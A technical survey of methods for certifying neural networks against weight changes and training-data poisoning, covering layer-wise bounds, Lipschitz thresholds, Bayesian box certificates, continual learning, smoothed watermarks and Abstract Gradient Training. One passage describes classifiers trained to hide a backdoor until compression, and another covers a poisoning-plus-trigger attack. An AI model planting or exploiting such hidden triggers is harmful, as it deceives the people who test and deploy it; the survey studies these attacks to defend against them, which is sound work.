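In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng, Zhao and colleagues computed how far the weights in one layer can move before a given prediction might change. They were concerned with fault-injection attacks, in which someone alters the numbers in a device's memory to cause chosen mistakes, and with quantization, in which a developer rounds the weights to a few bits to save space.

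Suppose the network assigns an input to class c. The margin is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class, and the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. The goal is to find the largest ε such that the margin stays positive when each weight in the layer changes by at most ε. No efficient exact method is known, so Weng and colleagues compute a smaller ε for which the margin provably stays positive.

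The method starts at the layer whose weights change. The earlier layers do not change, so this layer's input is a fixed list of numbers z. Each neuron in the layer computes a weighted sum of z. If each weight can change by at most ε, the sum can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in z, so it lies in a known interval from l to u. If the interval does not contain zero, ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation. If it does, the method encloses ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For the interval from −1 to 3, the slope is 0.75, and at a sum of 0 the lines give 0 and 0.75, while the true value is 0.

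Replacing every ReLU with lines gives each class score a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the changed weights. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box, so a program can quickly check whether the lower bound for class c exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. It then uses binary search to look for the largest ε that passes. The lines preserve some information about how quantities vary together, which plain intervals lose. But if two layers change at once, uncertain weights multiply uncertain inputs and the bounds are no longer linear in the changes, so the method uses intervals instead from the later layer onwards.

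Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks of up to ten layers. The table lists their results for a ten-layer network on MNIST, next to the largest change to any weight in an attack on the same layer.

| Layer changed | Certified change per weight | Largest change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

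The certified change falls by a factor of about 4,000 over four layers, but the attack's change falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues take both declines as a sign that earlier layers are more fragile. That may be true, but most of the fall in the certified change probably comes from the bound, which they agree gets looser with each layer it passes through. The attack also had to leave the labels of other images unchanged, which is harder than flipping one label, so its size is only a rough guide to how much change a single prediction can survive.

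They also used the certified changes as limits when rounding weights, which raised the accuracy of a rounded eight-layer network by around ten percentage points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But each limit was usually the median certified change over 100 training images, so the rounding could exceed the certified change for about half of those images. The rounded network therefore had no guarantee, though the certified changes were useful as a measure of sensitivity.

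### Why the bound shrinks with depth

A theorem by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, shows where the loss comes from. Take a network with L layers and let every weight in layer N, which is not the last, move by up to ε. Then for any two classes,

margin after the change ≥ margin before − ε × ‖z‖₁ × R(N+1) × … × R(L−1) × D.

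The terms follow the disturbance from the changed layer to the output:

- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values entering layer N. No neuron's weighted sum there can move by more than ε × ‖z‖₁, and ReLU never enlarges a change.
- R(k) is the largest row sum of layer k. To get it, add up the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron and take the largest total. If every input to the layer moves by at most some amount, no neuron's sum moves by more than R(k) times that amount.
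- D compares the two classes in the last layer. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that produce their scores.

The prediction is safe as long as the amount subtracted is smaller than the original margin for every competing class. Suppose the margin is 5, ‖z‖₁ is 10 and D is 5. If the changed layer is the second to last, the product has no row sums and any ε below 5/(10 × 5) = 0.1 is safe. Adding a layer between the changed layer and the last one, with 400 inputs per neuron and weights of average size 0.05, introduces a row sum of 20 and lowers the limit on ε to 0.005. A second such layer lowers it to 0.00025 and a third to 0.0000125. The certified changes in the MNIST table, which come from a different and more careful method, also fall by a factor of roughly 10 to 30 per layer.

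The real disturbance rarely grows this fast. The product assumes that every neuron moves by the maximum amount in the direction that most disrupts the next layer. In a trained network, positive and negative weights partly cancel, and one set of weight changes can't produce the worst case at every neuron of every layer. The product misses the cancellation because a norm measures the size of a layer's weights and ignores their signs.

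When all the layers change together, Tsai and colleagues add up one such term for each layer. The values of z in each term are also larger because they must allow for the worst changes in earlier layers. They conclude that only small changes are practical. They also trained a four-layer MNIST network with the bound as a penalty, together with a penalty on large row and column sums. Under an attack on the weights, its accuracy score, averaged over attack sizes, was about twice that of an ordinary network. These figures come from an attack and are not certificates, but they suggest that training can reduce the sensitivity that makes the product so large. Like the interval training of Gowal and colleagues, this method doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

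### The smallest change that breaks a prediction

One can also start from the failure and ask how small a change could cause it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact answer for a single layer. Suppose the layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, and the result has to move by a vector v for the network to give some chosen wrong output. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

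ΔW = v zᵀ / ‖z‖², with norm ‖v‖ / ‖z‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. In the last layer v is easy to find. If the margin is 2, lowering the winning score by 1 and raising the runner-up by 1 produces a tie, so v has length √2. If z has length 10, a change of norm 0.14 brings the prediction to the edge. For an earlier layer, one has to work backwards through the later layers to find v, which requires them to be invertible near that point.

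The matrix v zᵀ has rank 1. For several inputs, the rank of the smallest change is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change. A low-rank adapter can therefore make the change that does the most damage to a few chosen predictions, which is another reason to limit its norm as well as its rank.

The formula gives the smallest change for one chosen wrong output. Another wrong output might need a smaller change, so the result is an upper limit on any certified radius and doesn't certify anything by itself. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The minimum was 0.421 in the first layer and 0.104 in the fourth. When they trained one layer at a time to flip a label with as little change as possible, no successful change was below the formula's value, and the closest was 0.110 in the fourth layer.

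A second theorem gives a lower limit and allows changes in all layers of any architecture. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights, meaning the most that the list of scores can move for each unit of distance the weights move. To flip a label, the difference between two scores has to change by the whole margin. If the scores move a distance d, that difference changes by at most √2 × d. Any change that flips the label must therefore have length at least

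margin / (√2 × L).

How useful the theorem is depends on L. Evans and Tanner applied it to ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. For one CIFAR-10 image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a threshold of 0.0032. A change of that size, spread evenly, moves each weight by about a millionth. They then pruned the network, setting more and more weights to zero. The label was unchanged when pruning had moved the weights by 0.073, more than 20 times the threshold, but had flipped at 0.091. Pruning isn't designed to move the weights in the direction that flips the label soonest, so this gap doesn't measure how loose the threshold is.

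They describe the threshold as provable under their assumptions, but they estimated L only at the checkpoint itself. A proof would need an upper bound on L over the whole region, and L could be higher a short distance away. The same reservation applies to their largest example, Microsoft's language model Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights. For the inputs they considered, they estimate that compressing a weight matrix from rank 2,560 to rank 1,900 would leave the output unchanged. The more cautious Lipschitz calculation gives a rank of about 2,100. They say the 1,900 figure comes from a sensitivity analysis and is not a formal certificate.

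Their experiments with hidden behaviour show why even a small weight change can matter. They trained image classifiers to ignore a white square in the corner of a picture until someone compresses the network, and then to assign every picture with the square to one class. In a ResNet-18, reducing the last layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the attack's success rate from 10.0 to 98.4 percent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 93.7 to 93.3 percent, so a standard test of either version would look normal.

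### Adding up boxes in Bayesian networks

The bounds above certify one region around one checkpoint. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, so each draw gives a different network. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) compute a lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe, meaning that its output stays within a permitted set for every input in a given range.

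Their method repeatedly draws a weight setting, puts a box around it, and uses interval bound propagation to bound the outputs over the range of inputs and the box of weights together. If these bounds lie within the permitted set, every network in the box is safe and the method keeps the box. The boxes must not overlap, so the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of drawing a safe network. When each weight has its own independent normal distribution, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval.

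For example, the two-weight network from the beginning has an output above 5 for every setting in the box w₁ = 2 ± 0.1 and w₂ = 3 ± 0.1. If the weights have means of 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.05, each interval covers two standard deviations either side of the mean and has a probability of 0.954, so the box has a probability of 0.911. A neighbouring box with w₁ between 2.1 and 2.2 is also safe, since its lowest output is 2.9 × 2.1 = 6.09, and it adds 0.022 to the probability. At least 93.3 percent of the sampled networks are therefore safe.

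Wicker and colleagues report computing useful bounds in a few minutes for networks with millions of weights, on a regression task, an aircraft collision-avoidance task and MNIST. Linear bounds gave higher certified probabilities than interval bounds but took more computation.

The number of weights also makes certification difficult, because the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. If a box extends one standard deviation either way in every weight, each factor is about 0.68. With a million weights, the product is so close to zero that no feasible number of such boxes would cover a meaningful share of the probability. A single box has to extend about five standard deviations either way in every weight to hold half the total probability. Certifying a box that wide is realistic only if the distribution is very narrow or the network tolerates large weight changes.

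*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea to a Bayesian network's usual prediction, which is an average over all its possible weights. If a box of weights has probability 0.8 and every network in it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, the average is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because networks outside the box cannot contribute less than zero.

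Fine-tuning doesn't draw weights at random from this distribution, so the total probability is weak evidence about a fine-tuned model. Each box is more useful because it is an ordinary region certificate and doesn't depend on the distribution.

### Training inside nested boxes

A developer who controls the later training can require it to keep the weights inside a certified box. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) applies this to continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks without access to the data from earlier ones. Ordinary training then tends to overwrite what the network learned before.

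Their algorithm, InterContiNet, gives every weight a centre and a radius. For each task it has two phases:

1. It trains the centres in the usual way while keeping them inside the box left by the previous task. A formula ensures this automatically: the new centre is the old centre plus the old radius times a number between −1 and 1.
2. It fixes the centres and gives every radius the largest value that still fits inside the old box. It then shrinks the radii to lower the worst-case loss on the current task, which it computes with interval bounds, and stops once the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

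Each box lies inside the one before, so the final weights lie inside all of them and every earlier guarantee still holds. In one run, the network reached 95.3 percent accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set to 95 percent, its accuracy on that task could not fall below about 90.5 percent, whatever it learned afterwards.

The guarantee applies to the training examples of each task and may not carry over to new ones. InterContiNet estimates both accuracies from the last few batches, so a strict guarantee would need a final check over the whole training set. The interval calculation takes about three times as much computation as running the network, but only the second phase needs it.

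Wołczyk and colleagues used small networks. For MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the networks had two hidden layers of 400 neurons each, with about 480,000 weights in total. For CIFAR-10, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier. They avoided newer classifiers because most rely on batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using running averages, and later training would change those averages unpredictably.

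The table shows average accuracy over five tasks of two classes each, after the network has learned all five. "Task known" means the network has a separate output layer for each task and is told which one to use. With two shared outputs, it only has to classify an image as the first or second class of its pair, without being told which pair that is. With ten, it has to identify the exact class. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, and Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes to the old outputs, offer no guarantees.

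| Data and setting | InterContiNet | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without Forgetting | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, two shared outputs | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, ten outputs | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 72.6% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two shared outputs | 69.5% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
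| CIFAR-10, ten outputs | 19.1% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet performs about as well as elastic weight consolidation or better, so the guarantee loses little accuracy compared with other methods that restrict the weights. But on CIFAR-10 with the task known, Learning without Forgetting nearly matches training on all the tasks at once and beats InterContiNet by 20 percentage points. Many different weight settings give the same outputs on the old task, and a box around one of them excludes most of the others.

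The boxes can also collapse, because radii never grow from one task to the next. If each task halved them, a weight would have only a millionth of its original range after 20 tasks. Without the stopping rule, the second phase would shrink every radius towards zero, because a smaller box always has a lower worst-case loss. In the experiments, a stricter accuracy fraction made the boxes shrink faster. Wołczyk and colleagues regard collapse as a real risk for very long task sequences or very deep networks, and note that a malicious dataset could cause it. They didn't see it happen quickly in practice, and the network could still learn after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

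The paper tracks the shrinkage with the sum of all the radii, because the volume of a box is zero as soon as one weight is frozen. This sum doesn't show how far any particular weight could move. The guarantee can be very loose. With the fraction set to only 5 percent, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90 percent throughout, although the proof allowed it to fall below 5 percent.

### Smoothing over the weights

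Interval and norm bounds get looser with each layer because they follow the calculation through the network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing to the weights to protect models against theft.

Here, an owner watermarks a model by training it to give prearranged labels to a set of odd images, called the trigger set. For example, every photograph with a certain text printed over it might get the same label. An independently trained model would be very unlikely to give these labels, so high accuracy on the trigger set is evidence of copying. A thief may fine-tune the stolen model to remove the watermark. The certificate bounds how much the trigger-set accuracy can drop if the weights move by at most a distance ε.

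The owner makes many copies of the model, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, and measures each copy's trigger accuracy. The certificate concerns the median of these accuracies. A noisy copy counts as bad if its trigger accuracy is below some level y. In this example, 15.9 percent of the copies are bad before the thief shifts the original weights by a distance ε. The distribution of noisy copies shifts with the weights, and the question is how many copies could then be bad.

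For a given starting probability, the bad share grows fastest if the bad settings are all those beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Along the direction of the shift, the noise is normally distributed, and 15.9 percent of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above its centre, so the boundary is at distance σ. A shift of length σ moves the centre to the boundary, making half of the copies bad. After any shorter shift, fewer than half are bad, so the median trigger accuracy is still at least y.

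The same argument works for other distances. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For every shift shorter than ε,

median trigger accuracy after the shift ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of trigger accuracy before it.

This formula doesn't include the network's depth or number of weights, so it applies to any architecture. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues mention a 2020 method that solves exact optimization problems to find the smallest weight change that removes a watermark, and its test network had 150 hidden neurons. For the smoothing certificate, Bansal and colleagues estimated the quantile from 10,000 noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the estimate is too high. This sample is also too small to reliably estimate a quantile much below 0.01 percent, so the radius ε can't exceed about 3.7σ even for a network that tolerates the noise perfectly.

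Ordinary networks don't tolerate noise in their weights, so Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with noise added to its weights, which took about twice the usual computation. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 and text as the trigger, the certified trigger accuracy was 100 percent at a radius of 0.6, 93 percent at 0.8, 51 percent at 1 and 5 percent at 1.2. It was lower on MNIST, at 95 percent for a radius of 0.4 and 47 percent for 0.6. Increasing σ to 1.2 raised the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 1 to 98 percent. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 89.3 percent without a watermark to 86.0 percent at σ = 1 and 84.2 percent at σ = 1.2.

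These radii are hundreds of times longer than the 0.0032 that Evans and Tanner calculated for a network of the same type, though the two figures concern different properties. They are still short compared with fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues measured how far the weights moved when an attacker fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on as much data as the owner had used:

| Learning rate | Distance after one epoch | Distance after ten epochs |
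|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.85 | 8.45 |
| 0.001 | 19.93 | 45.73 |

At the lower learning rate, the weights moved outside a radius of 1 about a third of the way through the first epoch (one pass over the training data), and at the higher rate they did so almost immediately.

The watermark often survived far outside the certified radius. When the attacker trained the stolen CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs to reproduce the original's answers, the median trigger accuracy of the noisy copies stayed at 100 percent, and the model itself, without noise, kept at least 81 percent. The two measures could also differ widely. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning at the higher rate, the noisy copies still had a median of 100 percent, but the model itself scored 10.9 percent, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Under another kind of fine-tuning, the median of the noisy copies fell to zero while the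 model itself still scored 100 percent. The noisy copies are far from the model, since noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 11 million weights has a typical length of about 3,300, while the certified radius is about 1. A smoothing certificate for a safety property would likewise apply to the noisy copies taken together, and the single fine-tuned checkpoint that people run could still lack the property.

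Better bounds would not be enough to certify the model's ordinary accuracy over the distances in the table. Bansal and colleagues searched for the most damaging weight change within a given distance of a CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy fell to 80.5 percent at a distance of 0.6, to 67.1 percent at 1 and to 8.4 percent at 1.8, which is no better than guessing. Even the gentler fine-tuning run moved the weights 2.85 in its first epoch. A ball of that radius contains networks that do no better than guessing, so no sound method can prove that every network in it is accurate. Yet in their further tests, several kinds of fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy, by up to four percentage points. Fine-tuning had moved the weights a long way, but not in the directions that ruin the network, which a ball around the checkpoint has to include.

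## Bounding every outcome of a training run, from 2024

Some methods published since 2024 follow the training run to compute a set that provably contains every final weight setting training could produce from the permitted datasets. They then certify the model's behaviour over that set, rather than over a ball around a checkpoint. This connects research on poisoned data with research on weight changes, because the calculation starts from a poisoning budget and ends with an ordinary certificate over a region of weights.

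### From changed data to a box of weights

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a method of this kind called Abstract Gradient Training. It relies on a simple inequality. Let Θ be any set of weights that contains the reachable weight set, and let J measure the damage to a model, such as its error rate on some test examples. Then

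largest J over all permitted datasets ≤ largest J over all weights in Θ.

This holds because the worst permitted dataset also leads to weights in Θ. Computing the left side would require training a model on every permitted dataset. The right side is taken over weights in Θ instead of datasets, and the methods for region certificates can bound it.

In the basic version, Θ is a box with one interval for each weight. Its size depends on how far the tampered examples can deflect the run, so if the adversary can't change anything, the box is a single point, however far training has moved the weights. Leaving the certified ball within one epoch, as fine-tuning did in the watermark experiments, is therefore not a problem in itself. But computing the box requires the training data and the exact training procedure, so a developer cannot compute it in advance for a customer's fine-tuning run.

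### One training step with intervals

The box starts with zero width at the initial weights. For each batch, the program then does the following:

1. It pushes every example in the batch through the network by interval bound propagation, using the current box in place of fixed weights. This gives an interval for each output.
2. It works backwards through the network with the same interval rules, which gives an interval for each example's gradient. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a neuron that could be on either side of zero gets the interval [0, 1].
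3. It computes the smallest and largest average gradient that the adversary could cause by tampering with k examples.
4. It updates the box. The new lower end of each interval is the old lower end minus α times the largest average gradient, and the new upper end is the old upper end minus α times the smallest.

The third step depends on the kind of tampering. An adversary who can replace an example with anything could choose one with an enormous gradient, and then no finite box would be valid. Training therefore has to clip each example's gradient, which means cutting every component back to the range from −κ to κ. A replaced example can then contribute at most κ. For a batch of b examples, the average gradient for each weight is at most

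(sum of the b − k largest upper bounds + k × κ) / b,

and the lower limit mirrors this. If the adversary can only alter features or labels slightly, clipping is unnecessary. The program computes a second, wider gradient interval for each example as if it had been tampered with, and uses the wider interval for the k examples where this makes the most difference.

The program lets the adversary tamper with k examples in every batch. A guarantee for the whole dataset still covers only k examples, because all the poisoned examples might be in the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if the adversary can't control the order of the data, the poisoned examples will probably be spread across batches, so a guarantee that holds with high probability can cover more than k of them.

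### Two steps by hand

Suppose a model has one weight w, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on four examples, each with target y = 1 and loss ½(w − y)². The gradient for each example is w − y. The learning rate is 0.5, training clips gradients to [−1, 1], and the adversary may replace one example.

At w = 0, the three remaining examples each have gradient −1, and the replacement can have any gradient from −1 to 1. The average gradient is therefore between (−3 − 1)/4 = −1 and (−3 + 1)/4 = −0.5. Subtracting half the average from 0 gives the exact range for w, which is 0.25 to 0.5.

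In the second step, w is in [0.25, 0.5], so each clean gradient is in [−0.75, −0.5]. The interval rules put the average gradient between (−2.25 − 1)/4 = −0.8125 and (−1.5 + 1)/4 = −0.125. The new lower end is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.313, and the new upper end is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8125 = 0.906.

The true range is [0.406, 0.813]. The lower end of the interval, 0.313, starts from w = 0.25 but uses the clean gradient at w = 0.5, and no run can have both. When w is low, the clean examples pull it up harder, so runs that the adversary has pushed apart move back towards each other. Intervals miss this effect because they treat two appearances of the same uncertain number as unrelated, as with 3h − 2h earlier. The box can therefore certify that the output is above 0.3 after two steps but not that it is above 0.4, although both are true.

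The error also feeds into every later step. The table continues the same example for two more steps.

| Step | Weight without tampering | True range | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | [0.250, 0.500] | [0.250, 0.500] |
| 2 | 0.750 | [0.406, 0.813] | [0.313, 0.906] |
| 3 | 0.875 | [0.504, 1.008] | [0.223, 1.289] |
| 4 | 0.938 | [0.565, 1.130] | [−0.011, 1.706] |

At each step, the width of the true range is 0.625 times its previous width plus 0.25, so it levels off at about 0.67. The width of the computed interval is 1.375 times its previous width plus 0.25, so it keeps growing. Clipping eventually limits the growth to 1 per step but doesn't stop it. After four steps the interval includes 0, where training started, so it can't prove that the weight has risen.

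With a single weight, one could fix this by writing the whole update as 0.625w + 0.375 − g/8 before computing any bounds, where g is the replacement's gradient. This doesn't work in a network, because each gradient depends on many weights through products and ReLUs.

The bounds for a network are also loose for reasons that don't apply to a single weight. The program picks the k most damaging examples separately for each weight, whereas a real adversary has to pick the same k for all of them. The intervals also get wider as they pass through more layers. To reduce this widening, Sosnin and colleagues adapted linear bounds, similar to those Weng and colleagues used for region certificates, to work when every weight is an interval. These were tighter than plain intervals for deeper networks but sometimes looser for shallow, wide ones, so the program computes both and keeps the tighter one. Classifiers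 with many classes are even harder to bound tightly, because their usual loss function has particularly loose interval bounds.

### Experiments on small networks

Once training ends, the program runs each test input through the network with the final box as its weights. It certifies a prediction as stable if the same class has the highest score everywhere in the box, and as correct if that class is also the right one. The certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model the tampered training could produce.

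Sosnin and colleagues ran four main experiments. The step counts in the table follow from the dataset sizes, batch sizes and epochs they report.

| Task | Network | Weights trained | Batch size | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | All, about 650 | 10,000 | 205 |
| Classifying MNIST digits | A classifier using 32 features per image | All | 60,000 | 3 |
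| Detecting disease in retinal scans | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons | Dense layer | 6,000 | At most 34 |
| Predicting steering angles from road images | Convolutional layers and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons | Dense layers | 10,000 | At most 8 |

These runs are deliberately short and use large batches, because each additional step widens the box and a large batch dilutes the k poisoned examples. Sosnin and colleagues say that a useful guarantee often requires larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. In the electricity experiments, wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, and a higher learning rate sped up training but also loosened the bounds faster.

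The retinal scan experiment is the closest to a realistic fine-tuning problem. The researchers first trained a model to tell healthy eyes from diseased ones without any scans of drusen, the rarest disease. They then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might have been tampered with. If the adversary could only change labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch were mislabelled, or a fifth of the drusen scans. Below that number, fine-tuning was certain to improve the model. If the adversary could only change pixels, altering about 500 scans by more than 0.02 per pixel lowered the certified accuracy to the original model's accuracy. The first training stage used a method that makes a network resistant to small pixel changes, so an ordinary pretrained model might do worse.

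The paper also covers a backdoor attack, in which the adversary both poisons the training data and places a hidden trigger in the test images. Changes of 0.009 per pixel at test time lowered the certified accuracy below 50 percent even without any poisoning, so the main weakness in the backdoor setting was the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

Fine-tuning the steering network on a video with difficult lighting reduced its error on that video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of images that could be mislabelled, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each label could be. In one case, the adversary could shift 300 labels by up to 0.01 each.

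Sosnin and colleagues report that computing the box usually makes training take less than twice as long. A step took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on the electricity data, 1.6 instead of 1.1 on MNIST, and 53 instead of 42 on the road images. On the retinal scans, however, a step took almost ten times as long, at 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

### Following gradients or counting votes

The MNIST results can be compared directly with those of two older defences against flipped labels. Abstract Gradient Training certified more than the smoothed classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues when there were few flips, and less when there were many. The partition-and-vote defence, with 3,000 classifiers, certified more at every number of flips, but training them all takes about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds to compute the box.

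Voting changes the training procedure so that the proof doesn't involve gradients and holds however long each classifier trains. Abstract Gradient Training produces one ordinary model and can certify outputs that don't suit a majority vote, such as a steering angle. Training is unchanged, except that it needs clipping if the adversary can replace whole examples. The proof has to cover every training step, so it weakens as training gets longer.

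Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining weight bounds with the voting proof. A box of reachable weights could sometimes show that a poisoned shard's classifier would still give the same answer, so the proof wouldn't have to count that vote as lost. But shards are small, so one example makes up a large part of each batch, and the intervals are loosest in that case.

### Deleted examples and private predictions

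The proofs also cover changes made without bad intentions, such as when users ask a company to delete their data. The permitted change is then the removal of up to k examples. The program finds the largest possible average gradient by leaving out the k smallest gradients, and the smallest by leaving out the k largest. The resulting bounds are tighter than for any other kind of tampering because the calculation includes no unknown examples. In the two-step example, removing one of the four identical examples doesn't change the average gradient, so the box stays a single point.

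Sosnin and colleagues propose using this certificate for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. A common approach retrains part of the system after each request and takes it offline in the meantime. If a prediction is certified stable under k removals, removing any k examples and retraining would give the same answer, so a company could keep answering such queries until it has received k requests. The certificate doesn't remove anything from the weights, and they note that it doesn't fit the existing definitions of unlearning. Like their other certificates, it assumes the retraining would use the same starting weights and data order.

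The bounds can also help with privacy. Ma and colleagues used differential privacy to limit poisoning, and the reverse is possible too. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1, and a program adds random noise to the answer and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The noise has to hide the effect that any one person's record could have on the answer. In the worst case over all datasets, changing one record changes the answer by 1, which requires a lot of noise. But if an answer is certified stable under n′ replaced examples, changing one record has no effect on any dataset close to the real one. The program can then use a smaller value, called the smooth sensitivity, which is at most

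e^(−βn′), where β can be as large as ε/6.

With ε = 2 and an answer certified for 15 replacements, this comes to e^(−5), or about 0.007. The noise scale is then 6 × 0.007/2 ≈ 0.02. The standard method, which adds a different type of noise, has a scale of 1/2. Answers near the model's decision boundary don't get this benefit, because changing a single example might flip them.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, retinal scans and IMDB film reviews. Accuracy stayed close to the noise-free model's at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. The improvement was largest for the well-separated clusters and the large review dataset.

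### Exact answers for very small models

*FullCert* (2024), by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, appeared in the same month as the first paper on Abstract Gradient Training and takes a similar approach. Its bounds cover combined tampering with the training data and the test input, and they hold with certainty rather than with high probability. According to Sosnin and colleagues, whose Abstract Gradient Training is a competing method, the main difference is the adversary. *FullCert* allows a small change to every training example, while Abstract Gradient Training can also handle arbitrary changes to a few. They therefore regard *FullCert* as a special case of their own work. The distinction is useful because slight sensor noise affects every example, whereas a person who plants false records affects only some of them, possibly by a lot.

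Lorenz and colleagues later replaced intervals with mixed-integer programming, which solves optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. They solved a separate problem for each training step. Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with treating several steps, or the whole run, as one problem. Their test model had ten weights and trained for 14 steps on 128 points in a plane, and the adversary could flip one label. The table shows the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

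| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear programming over the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact solution of each step separately | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact solution of the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the box's width. Most of the rest arises because the box doesn't record, between steps, how the weights vary together or which label the adversary flipped. With so few points, the researchers could also retrain the model once for every possible flip. For each weight, some flip reached the exact limit. Even with exact limits, the box certified slightly fewer predictions than it ideally would, because it also contains combinations of weights that no single flip produces.

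Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, closed that last gap by putting the test predictions in one large optimization problem with the tampering and every training step. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the adversary changes it, and others record whether each ReLU is active. The solver looks for the tampering that causes the most test errors.

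The solver tracks two numbers: the damage done by the worst attack it has found, and a proven limit on the damage that any attack could do. It splits the problem into smaller cases until the two numbers are equal. The answer is then exact, which makes the method complete as well as sound. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose.

Completeness takes a lot of computation because these problems are NP-hard, and training makes them especially large. The network's weights are constants when only the input changes, but here they change too, so the problem contains products of unknown numbers. It also needs a yes-or-no variable for every neuron, for every example in the batch, at every step. For the small electricity network described above, that would be 50 × 10,000 × 205, or about 100 million variables. The usual loss function for classifiers can't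 be written exactly in this form, so Sosnin and colleagues used a simpler one.

They tested only models with a single linear layer, on three small datasets:

- **Iris:** 80 flowers with four measurements each.
- **Diabetes:** 320 patients with ten measurements each.
- **Half-moons:** 100 points in a plane, expanded to nine features each.

These models have about a dozen weights at most. On the half-moons data, with a one-hour time limit, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. For six or more flips, it returned only a bound on the worst case. On the diabetes data, it found that shifting 50 labels by up to 0.5 could keep the training loss from converging.

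The incomplete methods certified 0 percent accuracy in all of these settings, because each example has a large influence in such a small dataset. The exact method therefore proves far more, but on models much smaller than any network people would want to fine-tune. Sosnin and colleagues present it partly as a research tool for showing where the faster methods lose precision.

### Bounds on performance with new data

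A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. The average difference in loss is called the generalization gap. Classical theory bounds it through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the loss on any one example can change when one training example is replaced. A training example and a new example come from the same source, and differ only in that the model has trained on one of them. So if swapping them changes the loss by at most 0.02, the model's loss is on average at most 0.02 lower on its training data than on new data.

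For deep networks, mathematical formulas for this change usually give values too large to be useful, and numerical estimates are not proofs. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses Abstract Gradient Training to compute the change. The method finds a box containing every weight setting that training could reach after some examples are replaced, then bounds how much the loss can vary within that box.

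This gives a bound for the dataset that the developer has, but the classical result concerns an average over all the datasets that might have been collected. To connect the two, the method also looks at datasets further away. Let N be the number of training examples, and let Uₖ be a certified limit on the effect of one replacement, valid for every dataset that differs from the real one in at most k examples. Define

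B = the largest value of Uₖ × e^(−βk), for k from 0 to N.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of dataset,

expected generalization gap ≤ B × exp(β√(½N ln(1/δ)) + Nβ²/8).

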